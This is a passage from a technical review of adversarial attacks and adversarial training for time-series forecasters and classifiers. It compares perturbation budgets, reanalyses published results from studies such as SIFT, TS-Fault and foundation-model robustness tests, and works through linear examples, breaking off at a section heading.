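In the workshop paper, training with exponential decay made every model more robust than ordinary training did. The table shows the mean squared error on hourly data under an L2 attack with ε = 0.2.

| Model | Ordinary training | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.430 | 0.349 |
| LSTM | 0.301 | 0.259 |
| Transformer | 0.411 | 0.338 |

The 20-day average had an error of 0.280 under the same attack. Only the LSTM had a lower error, although Zhang and colleagues describe their trained networks as similar in robustness to the average.

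The strength of the attack can be checked on a linear forecaster, because the worst L2 attack increases each of its absolute errors by ε times the Euclidean length of its weights. The weights of the 20-day average have a length of 0.224, so its mean absolute error should rise by 0.045. The reported rise is 0.036, about 80% of that. The attack therefore missed the worst case even for a simple average, and the other errors under attack may also be too low.

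The journal paper adds the comparison with equal budgets and finds similar robustness. Its robustness table gives the risk, which is the average rise in the loss, under L2 and L-infinity attacks. It also gives the risk when the attacker can change only one input, averaged over the 160 inputs.

These numbers can't all be right under the stated definitions. Both larger budgets also allow changing one input by up to ε, so that change can't raise the loss by more than the worst attack under either budget. For small perturbations, the L-infinity risk is roughly the sum of the 160 single-input risks, so their mean should be about 1/160 of it. The printed mean is about 6.25 times the L-infinity risk, or 1,000 times too large. Dividing the single-input risks by an ε of 0.001 would produce this discrepancy. If that is what happened, comparisons between methods within the single-input column are still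 valid.

A more serious limitation is that the equal-budget Transformer for hourly data was trained with an L2 budget of only 0.001. Matching its robustness is little evidence of how ASAT would compare with a model trained to withstand larger attacks.

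## Training experiments with equal, sparse and structured perturbations

Most of the perturbations in the trading-volume experiments were tiny. *Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allowed much larger ones, of up to 30% of the range of the data.

### Large equal limits on telephone traffic

Ilbert and colleagues forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile-phone base stations in Milan, using seven weeks of data for training and one for testing. Each lookback window holds three readings, from 1, 2 and 24 hours before the forecast. They trained two LSTMs of the same design, one on unaltered windows and one only on perturbed windows. The perturbations had the same L-infinity limit at every time step, 0.3, with the training data scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers varied at random which of the three steps they perturbed.

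The table shows the mean squared error when a ten-step projected gradient attack alters all three readings in every test window.

| Limit in the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Detector and denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 |
| 0.1 | 0.0360 | 0.0532 | 0.0327 |
| 0.2 | 0.0678 | 0.0555 | 0.0553 |
| 0.3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 |
| 0.4 | 0.1737 | 0.0605 | 0.1014 |

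Adversarial training almost tripled the error on clean data and beat ordinary training only against attacks of 0.2 or more. When the attack altered just one reading per window, ordinary training was still better at a limit of 0.3, with an error of 0.0372, compared with 0.0532 for adversarial training.

The attack barely affects the adversarially trained network, probably because the network makes little use of its input. The call volumes have an average standard deviation of 0.26 on the same scale, so always predicting the mean would give a mean squared error of about 0.068. Relative to that error, the ordinary network explains roughly three-quarters of the variation and the adversarially trained one about a quarter. The training limit of 0.3 is larger than a typical standard deviation, and in the linear case a large enough budget makes it best to ignore the input.

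Some of the gap may come from too little training. Ilbert and colleagues describe updating the parameters once per pass through the data, with 10 passes for the ordinary network and 15 for the other. If they did exactly this, the networks had only 10 and 15 updates.

Ilbert and colleagues generated all the training and test perturbations by attacking the ordinary network, because a network becomes harder to attack as it trains, which would weaken the training perturbations. They therefore never attacked the hardened network directly, so its worst-case error could be much higher than the error in the table.

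The same problem affects their own proposal, shown in the last column. A classifier flags windows that look perturbed, and a second network tries to remove the perturbation before the windows reach the ordinary forecaster. This kept the error on unaltered windows low, even though the classifier wrongly flagged 39% of them. An attacker who knew about the extra networks could optimise the perturbation against the whole system.

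### Smaller equal limits

Krishan and colleagues found almost no trade-off between clean and adversarial error. They added perturbed copies of the data to the training set, with perturbation limits of 0.05 to 0.25 for household power (on a scale of 0 to 1) and 3 to 11 for hard disks (on a scale of 0 to 255). The table gives root mean squared errors, with a range where they reported results for several limits.

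| Data and attack | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, fast gradient sign | 0.076 | 0.117–0.375 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| Household, iterated | 0.076 | 0.129–0.458 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| Hard disks, fast gradient sign | 0.072 | 0.124–0.298 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Hard disks, iterated | 0.072 | 0.134–0.361 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Their headline reductions of 72% and 95% seem to compare the error under attack before the defence with the clean error after it. For household power, the average error under the iterated attack was 0.291 before the defence. The clean error after the defence (0.0802) is 72% lower, which matches the reported figure, while the attacked error after the defence (0.0949) is 67% lower. For hard disks, the two comparisons give almost the same reduction.

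On the hard disk data, the clean error fell by 82%, but adversarial perturbations may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary training on these data was unstable, with test errors of 0.31, 0.21 and 0.07 under three cross-validation schemes. Adding perturbed copies also gave the network more examples to train on. A control with the same number of randomly perturbed copies would have shown how much the adversarial part contributed.

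The household experiment can't show how limits should vary over time, because the model it attacked had a window of only one day. The hard-disk model had a five-day window.

*IdealTSF* (Wang, Lu and Zhang, 2025), a more recent forecaster, also uses an equal limit, set at 0.1, as part of a custom optimiser. The paper lists a step size of 0.5 for projected gradient descent, five times the limit, so after each step clipping sets the perturbation to 0.1 or −0.1 at every coordinate with a non-zero gradient. Removing the optimiser raised the mean squared error by 0.019 to 0.050 on four datasets from electricity transformers. But the optimiser also perturbs the network's parameters and takes extra tuning steps, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the perturbed inputs.

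### Sparse changes to other series

In forecasts of several related series, an attacker may not need to touch the series they want to mislead. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, give the example of someone who distorts the forecast for one share by trading in others. Their budget has three parts:

- The target series stays unaltered.
- The attacker changes at most κ of the other series.
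- No reading moves by more than η.

The budget is sparse across series but not across time. Within an altered series, every time step has the same limit.

Liu and colleagues built two attacks. The deterministic one runs projected gradient descent on all the series, then keeps only the changes to the κ series with the largest total perturbation. The probabilistic one learns a weight γᵢ for each of the d series and alters series i with probability

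κ × √γᵢ / (√d × √(sum of all γ))

These probabilities add up to at most κ, so the attack alters κ series or fewer on average. With ten series, equal weights and κ = 3, each series has a 30% chance of being selected. If the attack selects a series, it draws the changes to that series from a normal distribution whose mean and spread it has also learned.

Because gradients can pass through this random choice, Liu and colleagues could train an attacker and a forecaster together. They alternate between two updates:

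1. Hold the forecaster fixed and adjust the attacker to increase the expected squared error.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and adjust the forecaster to give the true outcomes a higher probability on the perturbed inputs.

The defender doesn't know which series the attacker will target or how many others they will alter. The training attacker can therefore change any series, and κ becomes a setting to tune. The training algorithm takes a value for κ but not for η, so it doesn't explicitly limit the size of the changes.

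The forecaster was DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that predicts a joint distribution for several series, in this case ten. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained it with random noise proportional to each reading. This noise scales with |x|, like the |x| factor in ASAT, but is not adversarial. The table shows the weighted quantile loss, which is lower when the predicted distribution fits the outcome better.

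| Data and attack | No defence | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, none | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, deterministic, κ = 1 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.170 |
| Traffic, deterministic, κ = 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, none | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.234 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, κ = 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, κ = 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.808 |
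| Electricity, probabilistic, κ = 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.647 |

Adversarial training helped most when the attack could perturb all the other series. It did worse than no defence against sparser probabilistic attacks on electricity data. Some of this could be chance, since the adversarially trained model's clean loss on electricity is 0.234 in one set of results and 0.215 in another.

Adversarial training and training with random noise both lowered the clean loss, and random noise lowered it more on traffic data. Yoon and colleagues also found, using DeepAR, that clean forecasts could improve without adversarial perturbations.

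On traffic data, the deterministic attack with κ = 1 slightly reduced the undefended model's loss. The attacker pushes the forecast towards a chosen value instead of directly maximising the loss, so a weak attack can move the forecast closer to the truth.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation computed on one model works on another. They altered one series with an attack on a single-series DeepAR model and fed the result to DeepVAR, whose loss rose from 0.288 to 0.322. An attack computed on DeepVAR itself raised the loss to 0.390, an increase three times as large. DeepAR and DeepVAR differ more from each other than the two LSTMs of Ilbert and colleagues do, but the result is still a reason to distrust robustness figures based on attacks computed on a different model.

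The experiments don't include adversarial training that perturbs all the series at once, so it is unclear whether training on sparse perturbations protects against sparse attacks better than training on dense ones would.

### How SIFT restricts the pattern of a perturbation

*SIFT* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the pattern that a perturbation can form over time. The method fine-tunes foundation models, which are large models already trained on many kinds of series. These models easily overfit a small new dataset, and SIFT is designed to make them less sensitive to minor fluctuations without weakening their response to trend and season.

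They begin by cutting the window into overlapping pieces, which become the columns of a trajectory matrix. For the running example (1, 2, 2, 4), pieces of length two give the columns (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 4). Singular value decomposition then finds the patterns that make up these columns, from strongest to weakest. The strongest is (0.51, 0.86), in which neighbouring values rise together, and it accounts for 98% of the matrix's squared size. The other is (0.86, −0.51), in which neighbouring values move in opposite directions.

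Longer pieces give more patterns, which Tang and colleagues divide into three groups. The strongest few form the core and usually capture trend and seasonality. In their tests, the core was typically the first 5% to 10% of the patterns. The subordinate group runs from there to between 30% and 60%, and the rest counts as noise. They justify the boundary between the subordinate group and noise with a result from random matrix theory on how large the singular values of pure noise tend to be, but they choose both boundaries using validation data. When there are several variables, they group similar variables and decompose a representative series for each group.

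A small convolutional network, the generator, then proposes a perturbation for each window. The method turns the proposal into a trajectory matrix, keeps only its subordinate patterns, and averages the entries that belong to the same time step to recover a series. If we treat the weaker pattern in the example as subordinate, this has very different effects on two perturbations of the same size:

| Proposed perturbation | After the restriction | Share of length kept |
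|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (−0.030, −0.006, −0.006, 0.018) | 18% |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.118, −0.094, 0.094, −0.070) | 96% |

The restriction nearly removes a uniform fall but leaves a zigzag almost unchanged. It is only approximate, because averaging can reintroduce some of the core pattern.

Tang and colleagues avoid changes to the core, such as a rise in the level of the series, because these should alter the forecast. By contrast, the covariance budget of Erdemir and colleagues, which was meant to imitate realistic attacks, favours changes that follow the usual correlations.

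Training has two stages. In the first, the foundation model stays fixed while the generator learns to minimise this loss:

−‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² + ‖core part of the proposed perturbation‖²

In the second stage, the generator stays fixed and the foundation model learns to make its forecasts for x and x + δ agree. A consistency term is added to the usual forecasting loss on the unaltered window, and a weight of 5 on this term worked best. The term compares the forecast for the perturbed window with the forecast for the unaltered one, rather than with the true outcome as in ordinary adversarial training. Because the generator is fixed, the foundation model could become robust to that generator's perturbations but remain vulnerable to new ones.

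These equations set no explicit limit on the size of δ. The penalty applies only to the core part of the proposal, most of which the restriction removes before the perturbation reaches the forecaster. For a linear forecaster, doubling the unpenalized subordinate part would quadruple the disruption, so the generator could always lower its loss by making the perturbation larger. In practice, the size must depend on details such as the generator's design, its learning rate and how long it trains.

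### The SIFT ablation

Tang and colleagues tested the perturbation part of SIFT by itself on UniTS, one of four foundation models they fine-tuned. The table gives the mean squared error on clean data, averaged over five runs and forecast horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain data from electricity transformers, Exchange contains exchange rates, and ZafNoo contains measurements of sap flow in trees.

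| Fine-tuning | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Exchange | ZafNoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.450 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.523 |
| With random perturbations | 0.431 | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.521 |
| With adversarial perturbations, unrestricted | 0.455 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.554 |
| With adversarial perturbations, subordinate only | 0.427 | 0.382 | 0.360 | 0.517 |
| Full SIFT | 0.424 | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.508 |

Restricting the perturbation lowered the error on all four datasets, most clearly on ZafNoo and ETTh1, where unrestricted perturbations had raised it. This is the most direct evidence so far that the shape of a perturbation can matter for clean error in forecasting. But it is weak evidence about shape alone, because the restriction also removes part of each perturbation. If the unrestricted perturbations were too large, shrinking them without changing their shape might have helped as much.

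Averaged over the four datasets, random perturbations lowered the error by 0.016 and restricted adversarial ones by 0.026. Random perturbations therefore achieved about 60% of the improvement, which is too much to call marginal, as Tang and colleagues do. The share was more than 80% on ETTm1, but on Exchange most of the gain needed the adversary. It would have been useful to test random perturbations confined to the subordinate patterns, to see whether the adversary is necessary once perturbations are restricted in this way.

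Tang and colleagues provide some independent support for treating the core differently. They measured how similar each group of patterns is across datasets, with higher scores meaning more alike. The core averaged 0.995 between related transformer datasets and 0.812 between these and unrelated data, while the subordinate patterns averaged 0.915 and 0.855. The core thus seems to reflect structure that related series share, and performance fell sharply when they set the core's size to zero.

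Full SIFT also combines the trend of one training example with the season of another. Across ten datasets, the complete method lowered average error relative to ordinary fine-tuning by 6% on UniTS and by 9% to 12% on the other three models. The error tables cover only unaltered data. In a separate test on a fine-tuned UniTS model, the generator's perturbations changed the forecasts much more than random noise of the same size. This shows that the generator finds directions to which the model is sensitive, but it doesn't show that training with SIFT makes a model robust to them.

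### Warping, statistical and smoothness limits in classification

Researchers have tried more varied budgets on classifiers, which assign a whole series to a category. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) measures perturbations with the global alignment kernel, which sums the similarity of two series over all possible alignments. An alignment pairs the time steps of the two series in order, with repeats allowed, so one can be a stretched or delayed copy of the other. In the paper's classification experiments, training against such perturbations produced more robust networks than earlier methods based on augmented data or new loss functions.

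Their group also used dynamic time warping in adversarial training for classifiers, in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022). Dynamic time warping uses only the alignment of two series that gives the smallest total difference between matched points, and takes that total as the distance. A heartbeat that arrives slightly late is therefore close to the original, although the two may differ greatly at individual time steps.

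Statistical limits keep summary features of a series, such as its mean or standard deviation, close to their original values. Belkhouja and Doppa combined these limits with polynomial transformations of the input in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022), again for classification. They argue that Lp distances suit images but not time series.

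A smoothness penalty discourages jagged perturbations, which are easier to notice. According to *Fre-CW* (2025), a paper on attacking forecasters, Pialla and colleagues added such a penalty to the iterated fast gradient sign method. Their work was also on classification, and they used the penalty in an attack, not in training.

A change that is small by one of these measures can be large by another. The table compares them on four altered versions of the window (1, 2, 2, 4), for which the linear forecaster predicts 3.1. The warping column gives the sum of absolute differences along the alignment that minimises this sum, and the roughness column gives the sum of absolute differences between the changes at neighbouring steps.

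| Altered window | Change in forecast | Largest change at a step | Warping distance | Change in mean | Change in standard deviation | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.9, 1.9, 3.9) | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1.9, 2.1, 3.9) | −0.04 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.6 |
| (1, 2, 4, 4) | +0.40 | 2 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.21 | 4 |
| (4, 2, 2, 1) | −1.50 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the third window, the rise to 4 comes one step early. Its warping distance from the original is zero, but the forecast changes four times as much as it does under the uniform fall. The last window is the original in reverse, which leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged but roughly halves the forecast.

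A classifier can often ignore such differences in timing, because a delayed heartbeat still belongs to the same category. Timing usually matters in forecasting, because the true outcome might well be different after an early rise or a reversed trend. Training a model to predict the original outcome anyway would teach it to disregard timing, so good results with warping or statistical limits in classification may not carry over to forecasting.

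The uniform fall in the first row has no roughness, so a smoothness penalty would not affect it, whereas SIFT would remove most of it. The opposite is true of the zigzag in the second row. The smoothness penalty is meant to hide an attack, while SIFT is meant to preserve the meaning of the window.

### Comparing shapes at equal strength

Researchers would need to match the budgets in strength to find out which shape trains the best forecaster. They could scale each budget until its attacks raise the loss of the same ordinary model by the same amount, then train one model with each budget and attack every model under every budget. None of these forecasting studies did this. Erdemir and colleagues came closest by matching the average size of the training perturbations, but they studied classifiers of tabular data.

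Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, matched two budgets in a different way. Their network helps to align a crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It classifies windows of readings from two radiation sensors. Since changes in the beam affect both sensors, each perturbation combines a shared part with a smaller separate part for each sensor:

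δ at step t, sensor c = aᶜ × uₜ + bᶜ × vₜ,ᶜ

Here u and v lie between −1 and 1, and a and b are the limits on the two parts. In the main test, a was 0.10 and b was 0.02, in units of each sensor's standard deviation within the window. Any reading could therefore move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the changes at the two sensors could differ by at most 0.04. An equal budget with the same maximum would let them differ by up to 0.24. Neither budget varies with the time step.

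The network classified 79.4% of 296 test windows correctly under the structured attack and 66.9% under the equal budget. The two attacks had the same largest change but differed in strength, because every structured perturbation also lies inside the equal budget.

Fink and colleagues found that how they handled normalisation mattered even more. When they attacked the normalised values directly, the network seemed to withstand the attack on only 9.5% of windows. When they passed the perturbed windows through the full preprocessing, the figure rose to 76.7%. Many of the attacks either broke the stated limits or stopped working. Forecasting models that normalise each window could give equally misleading results.

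They then fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples. Accuracy under structured attacks rose from 79.4% to 86.2% at the limits above, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice those limits. Clean accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of one window. They did not fine-tune a second network with the equal budget, so the gain could come from adversarial training in general rather than from the structure of the perturbations.

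## Attack experiments on which time steps matter most

Researchers can find out where in the lookback window a forecaster is fragile by attacking a trained model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran one of the broadest such tests on the released versions of six time series foundation models (TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS), without further training. They used eight datasets, covering solar power, electricity use, transformer readings, road traffic, cloud computing, weather, births and sales. In the main tests, each model received 128 past values and forecast at most 48.

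### A joint limit on count and size

Their budget lets the attacker alter at most a share r of the time steps and move each altered step by no more than a limit set by ε. With r = 0.25, for example, the attacker can change 32 of the 128 steps. Liu, Park and colleagues had earlier combined the two kinds of limit, but they limited the number of altered series rather than the number of altered time steps.

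An attacker does not know the future values, so the attack pushes the forecast away from the model's own forecast for the unaltered window. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for 300 steps and also used SimBA, which needs only the model's outputs. SimBA tries a change in a random direction, keeps it if the attack gets stronger, and otherwise tries the opposite change. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert readings into discrete categories, which makes gradient attacks impractical, so the researchers tested those two models only with attacks that work without gradients.

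The measure of damage is the relative error deviation:

(error under attack − clean error) / clean error

The error here is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. A score of 0 means the attack had no effect, and a score of 1 means it doubled the error. The table gives averages over the eight datasets and 16 combinations of r and ε, with the values for the lowest and highest datasets in brackets.

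| Model | Projected gradient descent | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
| Moirai | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| UniTS | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |
| Chronos | – | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |

The gradient attack multiplied TimesFM's error by about 34 and UniTS's by about 1.5. Differences in clean error explain little of this gap, although dividing by the clean error does make accurate models look more fragile. On solar data, TimesFM and UniTS had similar clean errors (0.36 and 0.42) but scores of 48.8 and 0.34.

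Oddly, the attack with full access to TimeMoE did less damage than the one without it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's gating, which sends each input through only some parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. If so, TimeMoE's low score in the first column is due more to the attack failing to find damaging perturbations than to the model being robust.

### Limits scaled by variance

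The first version of the study, from May 2025, limits each change to ε times the variance of the window, so rescaling a series changes the relative strength of the attack. With ε = 0.5, the attack can change each step by up to 0.1 standard deviations in a window whose standard deviation is 0.2, and by up to 1 standard deviation in a window whose standard deviation is 2.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a different limit, 2% of the dataset's mean at every step. This limit scales correctly when the data are multiplied by a constant, but it depends on where the measurement scale places zero. The table applies three rules to temperatures with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and converts every limit back to degrees Celsius.

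| Limit | Data in Celsius | Data in Fahrenheit | Data in kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × variance | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2% of the mean | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 × standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the standard deviation gives the same attack in all three units.

The variance rule does not bias comparisons between models on the same data, because the same limit applies to every model. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. TimesFM scored 48.8 on solar power and 14.6 on cloud computing, and some of that difference could come from the units. The algorithm listing in the same version gives the limit as ε alone, which would be equivalent if the researchers had first standardised each window to a variance of 1. The revised abstract of December 2025 describes the budgets as normalised.

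### The steps nearest the forecast

To locate the sensitive steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to each input value. They then counted how often each of the 128 positions was among the 25 with the largest absolute gradients in a window. The steps closest to the forecast appeared most often. If position made no difference, each would appear in about 20% of windows. Moirai also had sensitive positions that recurred across datasets, perhaps because it reads its input in fixed blocks.

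This method ranks the time steps but does not show how much they differ in importance. The 25th-largest gradient counts as much as the largest, even if it is a hundred times smaller. The map also depends on accurate gradients, which are doubtful for TimeMoE and unavailable for Chronos and TabPFN-TS.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and larger changes can rank the time steps differently. Su and colleagues describe an attack called AAIM that masks each time step in turn, measures the effect, and keeps the perturbation only at the most important steps. Suppose masking replaces a step of the window (1, 2, 2, 4) with the window's mean, 2.25. With weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), the forecast changes by 0.125, 0.025, 0.05 and 1.05, from the oldest step to the newest. The newest step still ranks first, but the oldest is now second, although its gradient is half that of the third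 step.

When the attacker may change only some of the time steps, the default attack targets the newest ones, so the error scores do not separately test the effect of a time step's position. A fair test would attack the same number of steps at the old end, middle and new end of the window, with the same perturbation limit, and compare the errors.

### Longer windows

Lengthening the context from 128 to 512 steps lowered the error on clean data, but it raised the error under projected gradient descent attacks with r = 0.5 more than sevenfold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to a larger attack surface.

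However, the budget grew with the window. The attacker could change half the readings, which is 64 in a 128-step window and 256 in a 512-step window. The limit on each reading may have grown too. In a random walk, the expected variance of a window is proportional to its length, so under the variance rule a window four times as long would have a limit four times as large. An experiment with a fixed number of changes and a fixed limit would show how much of the increase comes from the longer context.

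Even so, the budgets used in training differ more as the window gets longer. An L-infinity budget of ε at every time step lets the absolute changes add up to 128ε in the shorter window and 512ε in the longer one. Under exponential decay with γ = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 10ε for any window length. Training with that rule would do little to prepare a model for an attack on 256 readings.

### Attacks on a few steps

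*Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* presents an attack that searches for a small set of time steps to alter. Changing 10% of the input this way significantly worsened the forecasts of models built on large language models, including GPT-4 and LLaMa.

In the linear forecaster, the newest two steps account for 80% of the effect of changing every step equally. If a model weighted all 128 steps equally, attacking a tenth of them would have only a tenth of the effect of attacking them all.

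*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on energy forecasts, tested a sparse attack that changed 40% of the time steps. This attack did almost as much damage as one that changed every step, but it needed larger changes at the steps it altered. The detector also caught slightly more of the sparse attacks, missing 1.0% of them compared with 1.9% of the attacks on every step. A limit on the number of steps changed therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the size of each change, since tightening only one leads the attacker to increase the other.

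In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) choose when to attack a stream of data, rather than which part of the input window to attack. They report errors up to 2.42 times as high while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps. But they measured the error only at the attacked steps, which they chose because the model's prediction interval was unusually wide there. Intervals are normally wide when the data is hard to forecast, so part of the error would probably have occurred without the attack.

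### Loss measured by frequency

Some weaknesses are not tied to a single time step. A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves that each span the whole window. Slow waves capture trend and seasonality, while fast waves capture abrupt changes. In *Fre-CW*, Feng and colleagues use this representation to attack PatchTST and DLinear on six datasets.

Their attack pushes the forecast towards a target 10% above the true values by minimising a weighted sum of two losses. The first measures the size of the perturbation and the distance between forecast and target, step by step. The second compares the frequencies of the altered window with those of the original, and the frequencies of the forecast with those of the target. The perturbation budget doesn't depend on frequency and is still an equal limit of 0.25 at every step.

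The table gives the mean absolute distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target, averaged over the six datasets, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.313 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.241 |
| Direct optimisation, ordinary loss | 0.211 |
| Direct optimisation, with frequency loss | 0.200 |

Most of the gain over projected gradient descent comes from optimising the altered window directly. The frequency loss adds a smaller but consistent improvement. However, when the aim was only to raise the error on ETTh1, projected gradient descent was stronger, reaching a mean squared error of 0.574 compared with 0.513 for the frequency attack.

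Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found that SimBA did more damage when it added wavelets, which are short waves covering several neighbouring steps, than when it changed one step at a time. A separate limit for each time step cannot favour or forbid patterns that span several steps.

### Structural faults

Real sensors fail in ways that small perturbations do not imitate. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six datasets with four kinds of fault:

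- a brief shock whose timing is also distorted
- a break in the usual relationship between variables
- a change of regime during which blocks of readings go missing
- a sensor failure that spreads to other variables

They placed the faults in parts of the window that should matter to the forecast. They chose these parts using a score that gives higher values to change points, the peaks and troughs of a cycle, volatile stretches, and stretches whose removal changes a reference model's forecast most. The score therefore does not automatically rank the newest steps highest.

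The robustness ratio is the error with the fault divided by the clean error. The three foundation models had the worst ratios of the 21 models: 555 for TimesFM, 513 for Chronos and 366 for Moirai. An LSTM had a ratio of 1.07. However, a few extreme cases dominate these averages. By median degradation, Moirai ranked 10th and iTransformer, a specialised Transformer, ranked last.

The faults were far larger than typical adversarial perturbations. One of the 21 models repeats the last observed value, so the rise in its error shows how far the faults moved that value. Its mean squared error rose from 1.2 to 129.5. The first two kinds of fault barely affected it, so its mean squared error under the other two must have averaged about 258. If the data were standardised, as a clean error near 1 suggests, those two kinds of fault typically moved the last value by about 16 standard deviations.

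An LSTM's internal values stay between −1 and 1, which limits how much an extreme input can change its forecast. The foundation models normalise each window and restore its level afterwards, so their forecasts shift with the fault. Zhao and colleagues always score the forecast against the original future values, which is right for a broken sensor. If the regime had really changed, following the newest values would be a strength.

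Zhao and colleagues showed that large faults at important points can ruin a forecast. They did not compare their placement of the faults with random placement, so their results do not show how much the position contributed to the error.

### From sensitivity to a training budget

The foundation model study suggests that decay rules set the largest limits where many forecasters are most fragile, while the adaptive rule tends to set small limits there. This favours decay rules or equal limits over the adaptive rule for defending against an attacker who can alter recent readings. The case is weaker when the aim is lower clean error. In the trading-volume experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried scales based only on the inverse of the gradient, which give the most sensitive steps the smallest limits. These scales did only slightly worse than the full adaptive rule.

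High sensitivity to one time step is sometimes appropriate. The best forecast of a random walk is its latest value, so the forecast should be sensitive only to the newest step. Averaging the latest two values halves that sensitivity but raises the error on clean data. Suppose the walk's increments are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and an attacker who knows the outcome can alter only the newest reading. The table gives the expected squared error under the worst-case attack.

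| Largest change to the newest reading | Forecast from the latest value | Forecast from the average of the latest two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.39 |

Averaging is better once the attacker can move the reading by more than about 0.27. If the attacker can alter both readings, averaging is worse at every perturbation size, because both forecasts move by the full amount. The sensitivities are the same in all these cases, so we cannot use them alone to determine which perturbations the model should train against.

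Sensitivity also depends on the model. In the revised version of their study, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks computed on one foundation model transferred poorly to others, which they take as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses. They also found that simple adversarial fine-tuning made the models substantially more robust, even with data from other domains. A perturbation budget based on one model's gradients may therefore not suit another model, or the same model after fine-tuning.

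Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, limit the perturbation to what a detector would miss. They argue that real attackers worry more about being noticed than about staying within a norm. In their general set-up, a detector compares each incoming reading with earlier forecasts of it and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. The attacker can therefore make only small changes to a reading that is easy to predict, even if the next forecast depends heavily on it. A slow drift allows larger changes, because the altered readings also shift the forecasts that the detector uses.

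Adversarial training against attacks that avoid triggering the alarm lowered the mean absolute error under attack by up to 10%. The search for these attacks stops as soon as a step would trigger the alarm, so it can miss stronger attacks that a different sequence of steps would find without triggering it.

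## Attacks that must be consistent across time

Nearly all the attacks described so far perturb each lookback window separately. But overlapping windows share readings, and an attacker can falsify each reading only once, so every forecast that uses that reading must use the same false value. The attacker also can't rewrite readings that the forecaster has already used, and doesn't know what will happen next. An attack that treats windows separately can violate all of these constraints.

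### Two windows with opposite demands

Suppose a series runs 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, and a linear forecaster uses three-step windows with weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), oldest step first. From the first window, (2, 2, 4), it forecasts 3.2 for the fourth reading, which is 0.8 below the actual value of 4. From the second window, (2, 4, 4), it forecasts 3.8 for the fifth reading, which is 0.8 above the actual value of 3.

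If an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1, the worst attack on the first window lowers all its readings by 0.1, and the worst attack on the second raises all its readings by 0.1. The second and third readings belong to both windows, so each would have to be both lower and higher than its true value.

An attacker who must choose one change per reading does best by lowering the first three and raising the fourth. This has the full effect on the first forecast but only a fifth of the full effect on the second. The table also shows a cruder method, which makes the separate attacks consistent by picking one of the two windows at random for each shared reading and using its change.

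| Attack | Changes to the four readings | Rise in total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | Contradictory at the second and third | 0.34 |
| Best consistent attack | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.20 |
| Random choice at shared readings | −0.1, ±0.1, ±0.1, +0.1 | 0.12 on average |

### One perturbation for each recorded value

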